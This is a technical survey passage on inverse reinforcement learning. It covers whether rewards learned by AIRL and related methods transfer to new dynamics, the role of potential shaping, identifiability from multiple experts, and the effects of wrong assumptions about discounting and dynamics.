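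The smallest test problems had 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, with a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. When the learned reward term g depended only on the state, it recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g also depended on the action, it became a shaped advantage function. When the transition probabilities were redrawn, the agent with the state-only reward did as well as one with the true reward, while the agent with the state-action reward did only slightly better than a random policy.

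These problems suit the method well because the true reward depends only on the state, and because random transition probabilities almost always satisfy Cao and colleagues' exact condition. Two actions are enough, since with random probabilities a non-constant potential almost never has the same expected next value under both actions.

In the second experiment, a point moved through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal. It had to go round the left side of a wall during the demonstrations and round the right side in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced agents that reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the agents to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

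In the third experiment, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, that ran forwards. For the test, the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. The agent scored 130.3 on average over five runs. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when transferred directly. Agents trained on GAN-GCL rewards scored −43.4 when the reward took only states as input and −44.8 when it also took actions.

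An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the agent trained on the learned reward reached only about 41% of that score. If g had been the true reward plus a constant, as the theorem predicts under ideal conditions, the two agents should have done equally well. The shortfall could come from errors in g or from the difficulty of training an agent on it.

The GAN-GCL results are weak evidence about shaping because the method also did badly without transfer. On the healthy ant, it scored 460.6, compared with 1358.7 for GAIL.

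In the maze and robot experiments, g was a linear function of its inputs and h was a two-layer neural network. The state-only version was the one that transferred. Leaving the action out of g's inputs helped, but using a linear g may have helped too, because it has little room for a complicated pattern of shaping. The experiments don't show whether a more flexible state-only g would also have transferred.

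### The cost of leaving out the action

Fu and colleagues also compared how well the methods imitate the expert, the agent that supplied the demonstrations, when the environment stays the same. They used 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | AIRL, state-action reward | AIRL, state-only reward | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
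| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −226.0 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1358.7 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 140.2 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1642.8 | 1811.2 |

The restriction lowers the score only slightly on the swimmer, but halves it on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. During imitation, the agent trains on all of f, including h. If the true reward depended only on the state and the simulation were deterministic, the restricted f could still represent the expert's advantage exactly, so leaving out the action should not lower the score.

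One likely reason for the loss is that the true reward depends on the action as well as the state, since designers of simulated running tasks commonly subtract a penalty for the force the robot applies. Difficulty in training the restricted model could also contribute, and the scores aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

An engineer using AIRL therefore has to choose between a state-action reward, which can penalize actions, and a state-only reward, which cannot contain shaping that depends on the action. The state-action version imitated better on every task in the table, but it failed in the altered maze and with the disabled ant.

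### Attempts to reproduce the ant result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) tried AIRL on the disabled ant and could not match the published score. Their own method, *f-IRL*, compares how often the expert and the agent visit each state, and adjusts a state-only reward until the two distributions agree. Because the policy trains directly on this state-only reward, the method needs no second function for the shaping.

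In the f-IRL paper's main comparison, f-IRL scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a state-only reward scored 145.5. The AIRL score, 130.3, is the one Fu and colleagues had published. The paper also reports 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is from its best run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable with an average over several runs. The score listed for the transferred GAIL policy, −29.9, is Fu and colleagues' result for the maze. The correct figure for the ant is −58.8.

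In Ni and colleagues' experiments, AIRL also failed when the environment stayed the same. With 16 demonstrations, it reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and 1% or less on three other simulated robots, even after extensive tuning.

Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL differed from the original in at least two ways. Fu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimization, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from steps the current policy has just taken. Ni and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which also reuses stored steps from earlier policies. They also made g a neural network instead of a linear function.

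Later experiments suggest that the first difference matters. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) ran AIRL with SAC and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is on-policy. They trained new agents on the learned rewards in five transfer tests. Three tests changed the maze's walls, one gave the ant disabled legs, and one gave it legs twice as long. Rewards learned with PPO transferred well, especially when the new agent trained with SAC. In all five tests, that combination performed nearly as well as training with SAC on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent.

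Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the result. They argue that off-policy algorithms must multiply each update by the current policy's probability of an action divided by the probability under the policy that took it, and that this ratio makes the updates noisy. Standard SAC doesn't use such a ratio. It samples new actions from the current policy when it estimates future value.

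The published procedure trains the new agent on the classifier's complete output, including h. If the experiments followed it, the good results support the point that shaping computed from actual transitions doesn't have to be removed before transfer.

### A rank condition for transfer

Zhang and colleagues turned to the choice of algorithm because they believed they had ruled out the environment as the cause. They consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to check, and propose to replace it with a condition on a single matrix. Let P contain the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and let I be the identity matrix. Their condition is

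rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

Every row of P adds up to 1, so multiplying P − I by a constant potential gives zero. The rank condition requires that only constant potentials give zero.

An engineer usually doesn't know P, so Zhang and colleagues ask how often the condition would hold if each row were drawn at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. They use random matrix theory, which describes how large matrices with random entries behave. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values. As the number of states n grows, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero, and the others lie within about n^(−1/4) of 1. For 2,500 states that distance is about 0.14, so the rank condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agreed with this result. It still holds if a few rows contain zeros for known obstacles, although the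 singular values move further from 1 as the obstacles grow.

The rank condition in the matrix result is too weak to guarantee that rewards transfer. The three-state loop satisfies it, since P − I maps only constant potentials to zero there. Yet in that loop AIRL can learn a reward of 9 for leaving S and −9 for leaving A, which fails as soon as the agent can wait. Cao and colleagues' one-action environment also satisfies the condition, even though the expert's behaviour there contains no information about the reward.

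The proof's conclusion does not follow from its rank condition, which excludes only non-constant potentials that add nothing to the reward on average. The harmful potentials change the average reward, and excluding them would require comparing actions. The proof cannot make that comparison because it averages over the expert's actions to form P. The condition also applies only in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because γP − I has full rank for any γ below 1.

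The random model also describes a maze poorly. It gives every state some chance of leading to every other in a single step, whereas an agent in a maze can only move to neighbouring positions. The support for training AIRL with PPO therefore comes from the experiments, not the matrix argument.

### When the same action can have different results

The proof that AIRL recovers the reward assumes that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* that existing theoretical results for adversarial methods no longer apply when outcomes are random, and that the methods perform worse.

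The problem is that f must equal log π(a|s) at the optimum. That log probability has a single value for each state and action, but f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) changes with the next state s' the agent happens to reach.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If g is the true reward and h the true value function, f is 4.5 above log π(a|s) after the lucky result and 4.5 below it after the unlucky one. The classifier then gives a probability of 0.989 that a lucky step came from the expert and 0.011 that an unlucky one did. Once the agent matches the expert, each result is equally likely to have come from either, so both probabilities should be one half. The classifier's loss penalises such confident mistakes, so the correct g and h no longer minimise it, and training pulls h away from the true value function.

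Zhan and colleagues remove the dependence on luck by averaging over the possible next states:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s)

Here R is the learned base reward, φ is the learned potential, and the average uses a model of the dynamics that the algorithm learns at the same time. In the example, the two results now average 4.5, the correct contribution to the advantage. The paper proves that the added terms leave the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. For this to hold after the dynamics change, the algorithm must recompute the average with the new probabilities. Averages stored from the old environment would cause the same failure as the lookup table in the corridor.

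An error in the model of the dynamics also leads to an error in the reward. For any reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, Zhan and colleagues prove that some reward explains it under the learned model and differs by at most

γ/(1 − γ) × number of states × ε × R_max

where ε bounds the error in the transition probabilities and R_max is the largest possible reward. With 16 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 1.44 times R_max, which is larger than any reward in the problem. For a robot with continuously varying positions and speeds, the number of states is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Its main use is to show that in a finite problem the error disappears as the model becomes exact.

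Zhan and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks with added random noise, and it performed well. With ten demonstrations, its best score on Half-Cheetah was 888.6, compared with 463.9 for AIRL and 1567.4 for the expert. On a two-legged walker, it scored 2509.0, compared with 1170.5 for AIRL and 3109.4 for the expert. AIRL had ten times as many training steps in both cases. On the video game *Space Invaders*, played from images, the new method scored 323 and a version of AIRL adapted to images scored 148.

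These gains may not come from the new form of shaping alone, because the algorithm also uses its model of the dynamics to generate extra practice data for the policy. When Zhan and colleagues tested the two components separately, both helped. Their version of AIRL also had trouble on a deterministic task in which the agent balances a double pendulum, scoring 355.3 while GAIL scored 9324.4.

These experiments measure imitation in the environment where the expert acted, so they do not test whether the learned reward would still work if the dynamics changed. That is doubtful because the base reward R takes the action as input. Setting R to the expert's advantage and φ to zero fits the demonstrations perfectly, and nothing in the classifier's objective rules this out. Making R depend only on the state would prevent this solution. Fu and colleagues' argument would then extend to random environments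 that satisfy Cao and colleagues' exact condition, but the reward could not include a penalty for an action.

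## Demonstrations from several environments: removing shaping by changing the dynamics

A state-only reward can exclude shaping, but it can't penalise an action. An engineer who needs a reward that depends on both states and actions can instead use demonstrations from experts pursuing the same goal in two environments. Whether shaping fits an expert's behaviour depends on where the actions lead, so shaping that fits in one environment usually doesn't fit in another. For example, demonstrations from both versions of the corridor rule out the lookup table of advantages, because after the wall moves, an expert goes right but an agent using the table still goes left.

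### The equations for two experts

Let r be the true reward on states and actions, and let r' be another reward that explains a noisy expert equally well. In the first environment, r' − r must have the form γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), where E₁ averages over the next states under the first dynamics. If r' also explains an expert in the second environment, the same difference must equal γE₂[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s) for some potential Ψ, which need not be the same as Φ. The remaining ambiguity consists of all pairs Φ and Ψ for which

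γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = γE₂[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action. Constant potentials always solve these equations. They add the same number to every reward, which changes no behaviour in a process that never ends. Cao and colleagues prove that if there are no other solutions, then either the two experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward explains both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the same condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn r into the same new reward.

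Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With n states, the equations are linear in 2n unknowns, the values of Φ and Ψ. For each action a, the matrix of coefficients has a block

[I − γP₁ₐ, I − γP₂ₐ]

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under that action. (The minus sign in front of the second half doesn't affect the rank.) The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the whole matrix is 2n − 1.

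We can solve the equations by hand for the corridor. Suppose leaving G gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to S, so that the process never ends. The steps between S and L are the same in both corridors. Under their equations, the difference between Φ and Ψ at S is 0.9 times the difference at L, and the difference at L is 0.9 times the difference at S, so both differences are zero. The same argument works for R, and the step from G to S extends it to G, so Φ and Ψ are equal everywhere.

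Going forward from L leads to G in training but leaves the agent at L after the wall moves. This requires

0.9Φ(G) − Φ(L) = 0.9Φ(L) − Φ(L)

so Φ(G) = Φ(L). Going forward from R gives Φ(R) = Φ(G) in the same way. When an action's destination changes, the two experts rule out any shaping that gives the old and new destinations different potentials.

None of the actions whose destination changes leads to S in either environment, so the potential at S is still undetermined. A potential of −10 at S and 0 elsewhere adds 10 to the reward for leaving S and subtracts 9 from the reward for returning, and the resulting reward is consistent with both experts. The rank is 6, one short of the required 7. If the changed corridor also had a one-way door, so that going back from R left the agent at R, then Φ(S) would have to equal Φ(R). The rank would then be 7, and only constant potentials would remain possible.

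The two experts can also face the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can then be identified under the same condition on the dynamics that makes a state-only reward identifiable from a single expert.

### Transfer without full identification

Even without the one-way door, the leftover shaping at S does no harm if someone rearranges the walls beyond L and R, because the steps into and out of S stay the same. But it does if someone blocks the way from S to L, because an agent that tries to go left then stays at S and collects the extra 10 on every attempt.

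Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the experts in two environments also produces the right policy in a third if and only if demonstrations from an expert in the third would not narrow the set of rewards further. An engineer can check this condition by comparing the ranks of two matrices, without demonstrations from the third environment.

This weaker condition matters because full identification is sometimes impossible. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and of everything else in the state. Any reward that depends only on the weather can then be added to the true one without changing behaviour, so observing more experts can't rule it out. The added reward is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. Demonstrations from experts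 under four different wind distributions were not enough to identify the reward, and adding more experts did not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. Yet an agent trained on the recovered reward under a new wind distribution learned the same policy as one trained on the true reward.

The second test used a model from finance in which a firm with randomly varying productivity decides how much to invest. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the condition for transfer to a much more volatile environment still held. With the added assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the two experts' behavior determined the three weights exactly.

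### Nearly identical environments

These results assume that the engineer knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the rank condition and still give almost no protection. Cao and colleagues warned that estimation errors could make the equations unstable. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a two-state example to show how severe this problem can be.

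Suppose the two states are a dark room and a lit room. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in the lit room, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the first environment, the agent's next room is dark with probability 0.75 whatever action it takes. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in the dark room, "linger", raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

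An algorithm could learn the true reward with its sign reversed, −1 for each step that begins in the lit room. This reward fits the first expert perfectly, because actions have no effect in that expert's environment and it chooses at random under either reward. It also nearly fits the second expert, which, with β = 0.01, lingers on 49.8% of its visits to the dark room and would linger on 50.2% under the reversed reward. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors takes about 200,000 observed choices.

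In a third environment, the lit room is permanent and an agent in the dark room can choose to stay or leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in the dark on about 96% of steps. Averaged over starts in the two rooms, it loses 4.81 from a best possible total of about 16.2, with entropy bonuses included. (The paper's formula for this environment puts the choice in the lit room, but its results match a choice in the dark one.)

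We can see the problem geometrically by treating each reward function as a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. In this example, the shaping terms that one environment allows form a plane through the origin. The planes for two environments always share the line of constant rewards, and the rank condition requires them to share nothing else. But the planes can still be almost parallel, and a reward far from the true one can then lie close to each environment's set of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

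Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two planes. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other, and it is always zero here because both surfaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the constants. The rank condition requires only that this second angle is above zero. In the two-room example, its sine shrinks in proportion to β.

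Their main theorem bounds the loss in any new environment. If both experts come within ε of the best possible total under the learned reward, then an agent trained on it comes within

ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

of the best possible total under the true reward. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

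The constants make the bound too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. With the usual entropy bonus, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the bound includes a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst-case bound and that it may be possible to improve it.

They also prove that, with a single expert, the loss in a new environment is limited if the learner considers only rewards of limited size. The limit shrinks as the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics shrinks, down to a floor set by errors in fitting the expert. This agrees with the example of the sticking door, where a tiny change in the dynamics could do harm only if the learned rewards were very large.

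Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert theory on a grid with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. The wind pushed the agent an extra step with a probability that they varied from 0.01 to 1, and they collected between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the second principal angle. As the winds strengthened, the learned reward came closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than it had for the experts.

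### Choosing where to request demonstrations

If an engineer can easily change the environment but has to pay for each demonstration, it makes sense to choose the most informative environments. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing them, which builds on their measure of how strongly an expert's policy responds when the reward weights change in each direction.

Their method starts with a warm-up phase, in which it requests demonstrations from each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It needs this estimate because the strength of the expert's response depends on the reward. In the active phase, it adds up the information collected so far in each direction, requests a demonstration from the environment that would add the most in directions where there is still little information, and updates the reward estimate.

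Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The bound grows with the number of reward directions that at least one of these environments reveals. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For other environments, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term.

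In the first experiments, the method could choose among ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The table shows 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "even" sets, all pairs of training environments differed by similar amounts. In the "uneven" sets, some environments were similar to each other and others were unlike the rest.

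| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the even sets, nearly all the improvement came from using several environments, and careful selection added little. Selection mattered more in the uneven sets, where taking the environments in turn used many demonstrations on near-duplicates. With only one environment, a learned reward did worse than a copy of the expert's policy in both kinds of set, which weakens the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy.

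The largest saving in demonstrations came from choosing among 100 random mazes, each with 49 positions and up to three goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. But this version skips the warm-up, so the proof doesn't cover it. The two-phase method, which includes the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues set the warm-up to a third of the total because the length the theory requires depends on the unknown reward.

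The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If an expert can move freely but can't reach any goal, it chooses its actions at random, which shows that the reward is the same everywhere it can go. Demonstrations of failure can therefore be informative, provided the expert is known to be pursuing the same goal.

### Fixing the reward by convention

Econometricians usually have data from only one environment, so they resolve the ambiguity with a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward from those that fit the data. The standard example is Magnac and Thesmar's anchor action. Kang shows how to compute the selected reward from the equation log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), whose right-hand side is the soft advantage. If the anchor action in each state has a reward of 0, the equations for the anchor actions contain only one set of unknowns, the values V. These equations,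 one per state, have exactly one solution. Substituting that solution into the equation for any other action gives its reward.

In the cleaning robot example, the recovered reward depends heavily on the anchor. Suppose an analyst assumes that going back has a reward of 0. On the far square, going back leaves the robot in place and has a log-probability of −0.97, so V(far) = 0.9V(far) + 0.97, which gives V(far) = 9.7. Going back from the middle square has a log-probability of −1.52, so V(middle) = 0.9 × 9.7 + 1.52 = 10.25. The reward for going forward is then 10 on the middle square and, up to rounding, 0 on the far square, which is the true goal reward.

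A second analyst assumes that going forward has a reward of 0. This gives values of 0.25 for the middle square and 0.705 for the far one, and rewards of −1.90 and −0.90 for going back. These rewards are the advantages from the table for the cleaning robot. Each analyst's answer is the only one that fits their assumption, and both reproduce the robot's behaviour exactly, but only one is the robot's goal.

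More data from this environment could not reveal the second analyst's mistake, because the equations have a solution whatever the robot does and whatever the anchor is. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the anchor provides the other n.

Two experts provide 2n(k − 1) numbers about nk − 1 unknowns, not counting the constant. In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, with n = 18 states and k = 5 actions, that makes 144 numbers for 89 unknowns. The 55 extra numbers serve as a check, because they would normally fail to fit if the experts had different goals or did not behave as the model assumes. Passing this check is evidence about the demonstrators' goal, which normalisation alone never provides.

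*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes normalised rewards easier to estimate. It allows the same general kind of anchor as Hao and colleagues, which fixes an average reward instead of the reward for one action. It estimates the expert's action probabilities with an ordinary classifier, then solves for the values by repeated regression. If both steps use suitable models, the error in the selected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed steps.

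Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error in the reward weights on a scale that ignores directions that cannot be identified from the demonstrations, so they don't have to choose a normalisation. The squared error on this scale falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and they prove that no method can do substantially better when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward model is correct.

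Other researchers, like Ng and Russell, prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study goals that change over time and look for the reward that changes least often. They note that there is no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

An analyst can support a normalisation with evidence by measuring something other than choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives the example of medical records of patients' outcomes under standard care, which could fix the average reward in each state. In a simulation with 20 actions, its method used 5,000 extra records that listed states and outcomes but no actions. The mean squared error in the reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 when the same method used a correct anchor action and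 no outcomes.

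## Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator: discounting and beliefs about the world

Engineers can use a second environment or an anchor action to determine the reward only if they also know the demonstrator's discount factor and beliefs about the dynamics. Both enter the equation log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), and engineers usually have to guess them. A person may be less patient than the engineer assumes, or may think a door is open when it is locked. A wrong discount factor matters particularly for shaping, because the potentials along a path cancel at only one discount factor.

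### Shaping at the wrong discount factor

Suppose a learned reward contains shaping for a discount factor γ₁, and an engineer trains a new agent on it with a different factor, γ₂. Adding and subtracting γ₂Φ(s') gives

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s')

The bracket is potential shaping for γ₂, so it doesn't change the best policy. The last term does not cancel. If γ₂ is smaller than γ₁, this term rewards the agent on every step that ends in a state with a positive potential, and the reward grows with the potential.

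For example, suppose an agent is at a waypoint next to a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while staying at the waypoint gives 0, so the agent should leave, whatever its discount factor. If we add shaping with γ₁ = 0.99 and a potential of 10 at the waypoint and 0 at the goal, each step of staying gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and leaving gives a single reward of 1 − 10 = −9.

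| Discount factor of the new agent | Staying forever | Leaving at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.1/0.01 = −10 | −9 | Leave |
| 0.9 | −0.1/0.1 = −1 | −9 | Stay |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the leftover term is worth 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 per step. If the agent stays forever, the discounted total is 9, which exceeds the goal's reward of 1.

The agent starts to prefer staying once its discount factor falls below about 0.989. If the potential at the waypoint were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.98999, just below 0.99. With a large enough potential, any difference between the two discount factors can therefore make the agent prefer staying, and demonstrations don't limit how large the potential can be.

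Raising the discount factor reverses the sign of the leftover term, so the problem then comes from negative potentials. With a potential of −10 at the waypoint, staying there gives a reward of 0.1 a step and leaving gives 11. Staying forever is worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent leaves, but 100 at 0.999, so it stays.

Some shaping is still harmless when only the discount factor changes. If the potential is the expert's optimal value function, the shaped reward is the advantage, so an agent with any discount factor gets the highest possible total, 0, by doing what the expert did. The advantage did mislead the agent in the corridor when the wall moved.

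### How impatience and false beliefs become rewards

The learner can also be wrong about the expert's own discount factor. Suppose a noisy expert uses γ₂ and the learner assumes γ₁. We can rewrite the expert's action values as

r(s,a) + γ₂E[V(s')] = {r(s,a) − (γ₁ − γ₂)E[V(s')]} + γ₁E[V(s')]

The reward in braces explains the expert's behaviour perfectly under the learner's assumption. If the expert is less patient than the learner assumes, the learner mistakes this impatience for a dislike of states with good prospects. An agent that trains on this reward in the same environment, with γ₁ and the same entropy bonus, copies the expert's behaviour exactly, so the error can't be detected in the training environment.

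False beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose someone demonstrating the route through the corridor doesn't know that the wall has moved, so they go left and keep pushing at it. A learner that assumes the demonstrator knows about the wall can explain this only by assigning pushing a reward of at least 0.1 a step, if reaching the goal is worth 1. A learner given the demonstrator's actual beliefs could explain the same behaviour with the goal reward alone. People who compare pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrating can also have false beliefs.

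A good fit to the data doesn't rule out such errors, because the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions still lead to a usable reward in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Let f be the learner's model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into a policy, and g the way the demonstrator actually does so. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and chooses a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. They also require that the learner would infer a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy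 that g can.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires only that two rewards have the same optimal policies, while the stronger one requires that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

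Besides the perfect expert and the maximum-entropy expert, the analysis covers the Boltzmann-rational expert, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Q is the ordinary optimal action value, without entropy bonuses, and a lower β makes the choices noisier. The table shows which errors each model tolerates if the assumed discount factor and dynamics are correct.

| Learner's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
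|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level β |
| Maximum-entropy expert | No simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

The Boltzmann model tolerates many wrong assumptions about the demonstrator because it treats the most frequent action as the best. This is correct for a demonstrator who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, even though the model gets the frequencies wrong. A maximum-entropy expert, by contrast, may often take a slightly worse action because it leads to states with more room for random choice. A wrong noise level or entropy weight is harmless because it has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant.

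Wrong assumptions about the discount factor or the dynamics are much more harmful. Suppose a model's predicted behaviour doesn't change when potential shaping is added to the reward at the model's own discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator follows the same model with any other discount factor, the learner isn't guaranteed to infer a reward with even the right optimal policies. This holds in every environment where the choice of action affects the next state in at least one state. They prove the same for wrong dynamics if S'-redistribution doesn't change the model's predictions. All three standard models meet both conditions.

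The result can fail if the learner knows more about the reward. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. The theorem also applies only if the optimal policies must be exactly right. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies, but left the question for later work.

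### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), did not support this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the same conditions as before, a learner with the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics has no guarantee that its inferred reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds for an error of any size, so assuming a discount factor of 0.99 when the true one is 0.989 removes the guarantee just as assuming 0.5 would.

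Their explanation uses an agent that can go from a start to an end either directly or through a middle state. Adding γ₁x to the reward for the step into the middle state and subtracting x from the reward for the step out of it has no net effect when the discount factor is γ₁. But when it is γ₂, the route through the middle state gains (γ₁ − γ₂)x, and x can be any size. If γ₁ = 0.99, γ₂ = 0.98 and x = 1,000, the gain is 10. For wrong dynamics, the proof moves reward among the possible next states, as in the example of the sticking door.

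A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with a finite number of demonstrations. It covers any model in which a small change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour, including both noisy models. If the learner must consider all rewards of some fixed size, no level of accuracy in the observed policy guarantees a distance below 1, because demonstrators with weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, since a large shaping term can make a reward large without affecting the demonstrator's choices.

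People may not have a single discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Someone who does this prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1.5 on the next step, which is worth only 0.75 to them. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they prefer the larger one, which is now worth 0.125 to them, compared with about 0.09 for the smaller. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

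### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can lead it to infer a reward very different from the true one. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a demonstrator who causes this failure but differs from the model only in tiny intervals around those actions. They think errors are unlikely to fall in exactly those places in practice.

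Their main theorem covers rewards that depend on a list of unknown parameters θ. It assumes that the data single out one value of θ and that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive constant c. The theorem then gives

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

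where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the model, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. It measures how much worse the model predicts the demonstrator's actions than the demonstrator's true probabilities would.

With unlimited data, the learner's θ fits the demonstrator at least as well as the true θ does. The model with the true θ predicts the demonstrator worse than a perfect model by D, and no model can predict better than a perfect one, so the two fits differ by at most D. Because of the curvature, a true θ at distance d from the learner's must fit worse by at least cd²/2, so d² is at most 2D/c. Hong and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator is log-concave, but this argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, where an engineer can check it.

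They also bound D for particular mistakes. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is

2 × number of actions × R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

and for wrong dynamics it grows in proportion to the largest error in the transition probabilities. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. Even a model that considers all five actions equally likely has a D of at most log 5, or about 1.6. The bound therefore shows that D vanishes as the discount factors approach each other, but it says little about the size of D for a realistic mistake.

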